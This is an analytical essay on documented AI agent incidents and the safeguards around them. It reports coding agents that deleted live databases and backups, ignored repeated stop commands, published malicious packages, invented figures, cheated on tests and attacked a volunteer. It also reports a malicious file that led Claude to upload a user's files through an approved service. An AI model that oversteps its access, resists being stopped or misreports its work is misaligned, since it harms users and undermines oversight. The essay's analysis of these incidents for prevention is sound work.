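*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) draws on press coverage to describe an incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. In April 2026, a coding agent running on a Claude Opus model was working in the company's staging environment, a rehearsal copy of its systems. After running into a problem with a credential, the agent deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds. Rental companies could no longer see their reservations or customer records. Recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old copy stored elsewhere, so some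 recent data was permanently lost.

Nothing kept an agent with a staging task out of the live system, or stopped whoever deleted the database from deleting its backups too. An administrator could have found the first gap by listing everything allowed by the credentials the agent could reach, and the second by deleting a dummy database and checking whether its backups survived. A person watching the agent would have been little help, since nine seconds is barely enough time to read the command.

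The cause of an outage at Amazon in December 2025 is disputed. According to the press report that Halamish and Tokarev summarise, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was troubleshooting a live environment when it chose to delete and rebuild part of it. The AWS service that customers use to analyse their costs was down for about 13 hours. Amazon blames human error, saying that the access permissions were wrong and that the same thing could have happened with any tool.

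Both explanations can be true, and in either case the missing limit was a rule that no single account may delete a live environment without a second person's approval. The policy checks AWS offers customers could have shown in advance that the permissions allowed the deletion, if someone had first specified that they shouldn't. The dispute matters more for counting incidents, because whoever counts them has to decide whether to attribute this one to the agent.

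An incident at Meta would have been much harder to foresee. *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, an incident register kept by the access-control software vendor Oso, describes an engineer who asked an internal agent to analyse a question on a company forum. The agent posted its answer there without approval. A second employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to access. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

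A comparison of the forum before and after the agent's work would have shown only one extra post, and a check of its permissions would not have revealed the exposed systems, because the agent never touched them. The exposure happened through a person who acted on the agent's advice. Requiring human approval for each post might have prevented it, but only if the approver had recognised the advice as bad.

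### How the incident collections count

The Cyera count is the most direct attempt to add up damage of this kind. Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, a data-security company with a commercial interest in the problem. They gathered 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, using incident databases, research, the security press and online discussions. A Claude model sorted the records, and the research team reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases that mattered to companies, including 188 without an outside attacker.

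The totals are not fully consistent. Halamish and Tokarev first describe the 188 cases as ones in which an AI system harmed an organisation without an attacker, and later as ones involving live company systems. Their three categories contain 59 cases of weak or bypassed access controls, 22 of exposed data and 137 of actual damage, for a total of 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Some cases may belong to more than one category.

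The definition is also broad. The damage category includes robotaxis that stopped and stranded their passengers. The exposed data includes customer records from a home-services company whose database was open to the public, a storage mistake that can happen without an agent. Three cases each involve a bill of exactly $47,000 from an agent stuck in a loop, so some of them may be the same story retold.

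Within the damage category, 65 of the 137 cases are deletions, 30 are service disruptions, 23 are silent errors such as invented records, and 19 are financial losses. Deletions may be the most common kind of damage, or they may be overrepresented because a missing database is much easier to notice than a wrong number in a report. Runaway bills are the easiest to prevent. In one case, an agent that kept retrying a failed step spent $4,200 in three hours because nothing stopped it. A spending cap would have limited the loss, and an operator can test a cap by setting it to one dollar and checking that spending stops there.

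Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked for cases of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what developers or users want. They also counted behaviour that was only covert or only misaligned. They searched X for posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting trouble and included a screenshot or a link to a conversation.

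| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after a quick check by a language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging posts about the same event | 698 |

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest qualifying score. This score means that the post contains clear evidence and a mundane explanation is less plausible, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there is some doubt about the post's credibility. Only one incident scored 8 and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, a volunteer rejected an agent's contribution to a widely used software library, and the agent then published a blog post attacking the volunteer.

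Claude Opus 4.6 assigned the scores. On 52 test posts, its scores agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers' scores agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This is reassuring, although an average of two people's scores varies less than one person's and is easier to match. The scale of the search is a bigger worry. If the model wrongly promoted just one in 1,000 of the posts that should have failed, about 180 of the 895 would be false alarms, and a test on 52 posts can't detect an error rate that low.

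Many of the incidents, such as one in which an agent invented viewing figures, involved no damage to a system. Some of the others were serious. One agent destroyed an entire live environment, including a database with two and a half years of students' work. Another, asked to clear a cache, deleted everything on a user's second drive. A third published malicious packages to a public package store and kept going after the user told it to stop. The user then could not remove the packages. Still, Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that most of the harm was small or easy to repair.

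METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the smallest collection, with 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR found 18 of them in its own tests of what models can do, so at most 26 could come from real use. Companies shared two of those 26 anonymously, and the other 24 come from public documents. METR believes that most of the 24 happened in real use.

Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts depend on what developers publish, so a developer that wrote nothing about its agents' misconduct would have contributed no public cases, however often its agents misbehaved. METR also picked the most interesting cases from its own tests, in which it had found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating.

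None of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased its tracks, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, an agent that did erase its tracks would be much less likely to be in the collection. METR acknowledges that there may be much more severe incidents that companies did not notice or report.

METR and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience both looked for misconduct, so their collections leave out much accidental damage. METR counts only deliberate acts, and the Centre instructed its scoring model to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. An agent that restarted the login server without knowing that 200 other servers depended on it might not appear in either collection, though its owner would care just as much about the outage.

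News-based databases have gaps of their own. The AI Incident Database, which catalogues harm from all kinds of AI, added 148 entries from May to July 2026, according to Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that such databases favour newsworthy stories and can take months to add one. *AI agent system users*, from the AI Incident Database, lists the case of Matt Shumer, a well-known investor who reported in July 2026 that an OpenAI agent had deleted most of the files in his home directory during a cleanup. If a less well-known user had lost the same files, the incident might have gone unrecorded. Cyera drew on the AI Incident Database, so adding the collections' totals would count some events twice.

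### Why a count gives no failure rate

The number of incidents in a collection depends on three quantities:

$$N = T \cdot p \cdot q$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks that agents performed, $p$ is the chance that a task leads to an incident, and $q$ is the chance that someone reports the incident and the collector finds it. An organisation deciding whether to deploy an agent needs to know $p$, but the collections provide only $N$.

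The Centre's 698 incidents are consistent with almost any value of $p$. If agents had performed a million tasks and half of all incidents had come to light, $p$ would be 0.14%. If they had performed 10 billion tasks and 1% of incidents had come to light, $p$ would be 0.0007%, which is 200 times lower. Cyera's data doesn't give $p$ either. Its 7,246 records are all reports of incidents, so dividing its 188 cases by them gives the share of reports that met Cyera's criteria, 2.6%.

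Trends in incident counts are also hard to interpret. Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in their first month and 319 in their last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts flagged as possible reports of scheming increased only 1.7-fold over the same period, which is their main reason for thinking that greater attention doesn't fully explain the rise. But they accept that the cause may be wider use of agents or more reporting of good evidence. If agents performed ten times as many tasks in the last month as in the first, and users were equally likely to report trouble, the chance of an incident per task would have roughly halved despite the higher count.

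Cyera's count also rose. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sudden jump in December, which they link to the spread of coding agents among companies. That explanation mostly concerns $T$. Wider adoption means that more agents could do harm, but it is no reason to think that agents became more dangerous per task.

The Centre now runs a continuing project, the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from AISI. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports that the Observatory logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice June's total. The July figure is close to the 319 cases the Centre found in the month to 12 March. If its method stayed the same, the monthly count must have fallen by about half by June, which suggests that a single month's doubling is weak evidence of a trend.

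Surveys of companies use the number of enterprises as the denominator, so they don't measure how often agents act out of scope per task. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on one such survey, by the research firm EMA. An enterprise that gives agents enough work is likely to see even rare behavior at least once. If each enterprise had run 100 independent tasks, a rate of about 1% per task would be enough for 65% of them to see at least one case. If each had run 10,000 tasks, the rate would be about 0.01%.

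AI developers and cloud providers could calculate a failure rate, because they can log tasks as well as failures. METR has called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have the worst ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved. They could also search the training data for how often similar behaviour had occurred. These investigations would reveal much more about why agents misbehave, but outsiders could calculate a failure rate only if companies also published how many tasks their agents had performed.

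### What users approve

Many limits depend on a person approving the agent's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before writing a file, running a command or using the network. According to Anthropic, users approved about 93% of these requests and reviewed each one less carefully as they saw more of them.

The 93% approval rate could come from careful or careless users, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. Suppose 10 requests in every 1,000 would cause damage. Users who approve 93% refuse 70. Careful users could refuse all 10 harmful requests and 60 harmless ones, while users who chose which 70 to refuse at random would refuse 0.7 of the harmful ones on average. To find out how well approval enforces a limit, an organisation would have to slip some harmful requests into a safe copy of the system and count how many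 its staff refuse.

Even an attentive user can judge an approval request only by the information in it. Restarting one server looks routine unless the user is also told that 200 others need it for logins. The user may also give the agent harmful instructions. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending out secret credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeated runs. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network access would have helped, since the instructions came from the user, whose judgement the system trusted.

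Anthropic's first remedy for careless approvals was a sandbox in which Claude Code can read files and change those in its project folder without asking, but has no network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84%, and users may well read the remaining ones more carefully. For actions that no longer need approval, the sandbox is the limit, so little stops the agent from deleting the wrong files inside the project folder.

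A later feature, auto mode, uses an automatic check to approve the safer actions. It catches about 83% of overeager actions, meaning those that go beyond what the user wanted, before they happen. The other 17% get through. If each attempt had the same independent chance of slipping past, an agent that made five such attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

$$1 - 0.83^5 \approx 0.61$$

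Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. An agent that tries the same thing five times may fail or succeed all five times, depending on whether the check detects that kind of action. The 83% figure also does not account for the size of the actions. An automatic check of this quality is worth having, but it does not set an upper limit on the damage.

Experienced users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often while it works. This is a sensible way to supervise a long task if any damage happens slowly enough to notice and the agent stops when told to. PocketOS lost its database too quickly for anyone to interrupt. In a case that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails and ignored several commands to stop.

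Containment can also make supervision harder. Companies that tried Cowork, Anthropic's desktop product, found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine where the agent's code ran. Administrators can export a log afterwards, but Anthropic admits this is no substitute for live monitoring. An organisation that moved its agents into such a machine might record fewer incidents only because it could detect fewer of them.

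### What access to a service includes

Anthropic's Cowork could send data only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs in order to function. An outside party reported that a malicious file in a user's folder could cause Claude to upload the user's other files to a stranger's account on that service. The filter allowed such uploads because it checked only whether the destination was approved. Anthropic now also checks that each request belongs to the user's own session.

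An agent that is allowed to contact a service is therefore allowed to use everything the service offers. When a tester tries an unapproved website and the connection fails, this shows that the filter works, but not what the agent can do through approved services. To find that out, the tester has to go through each approved service's functions and ask what the worst use of each would be. For example, if a company approves a package store so that its agent can download software, the agent may also be able to publish software there, because the address is the same.

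### Which safeguards developers use

Usage data from one product can't show how other companies limit their agents. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 agent developers from different product teams at IBM for about an hour each. The developers ranked five risks to their product, then drew a diagram of one risk their team had tried to reduce, with its causes, consequences and the safeguards against both. The table shows how many developers described each type of safeguard.

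| Safeguard | Developers, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Fixed workflows, responses or output formats | 15 |
| Checks on the agent's actions and results | 14 |
| General software practices such as backups, monitoring and code review | 14 |
| Filtering of the data that goes in and out | 11 |
| Access control for data and tools | 9 |
| Narrowly defined or restricted tools | 8 |
| Approval or revision by a person | 7 |
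| Easier or narrower goals | 5 |
| Attempts by the agent to correct itself | 5 |
| Time or step limits | 3 |

Each developer analysed only one risk, so these figures show which safeguards came to mind for that risk, not that 28 of the 35 products lack human approval. All the developers had dealt with such risks before, so they may be more careful than the industry as a whole. Lee and colleagues also warn against generalising from one company.

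Access control and restricted tools limit what an agent can reach, and time limits restrict how long it can run, but no safeguard on the list caps the number of other systems that may fail. Some developers made their agents' actions reversible, which comes closer to limiting damage, but two pointed out that not every action can be undone.

The most popular safeguard, a fixed workflow, makes an agent more like an ordinary script, so it is easier to verify but less useful in situations nobody planned for. Twelve developers described this kind of conflict between safety and performance, and 22 said that safeguards added engineering work.

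Seventeen developers worried that the safeguards were themselves inconsistent. Many checks on agents' actions use another language model, which can also make mistakes, and one developer called such a check "another point of failure". Developers also doubted rules that exist only in an agent's instructions, because the agent may break them. On one team, the company's security staff flagged an agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains every other folder on the machine.

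Ten developers struggled to assess risks, often because they lacked realistic examples to test on or doubted that benchmarks matched live conditions. Fifteen either said they had little control over risks in components that other teams had built or regarded some risks as someone else's job. One had found a vulnerability in another team's tool, but that team did not consider it a priority, so the developer's team had to work around it. Divided ownership is normal on shared infrastructure, because the team that builds an agent rarely owns all the systems the agent could damage.
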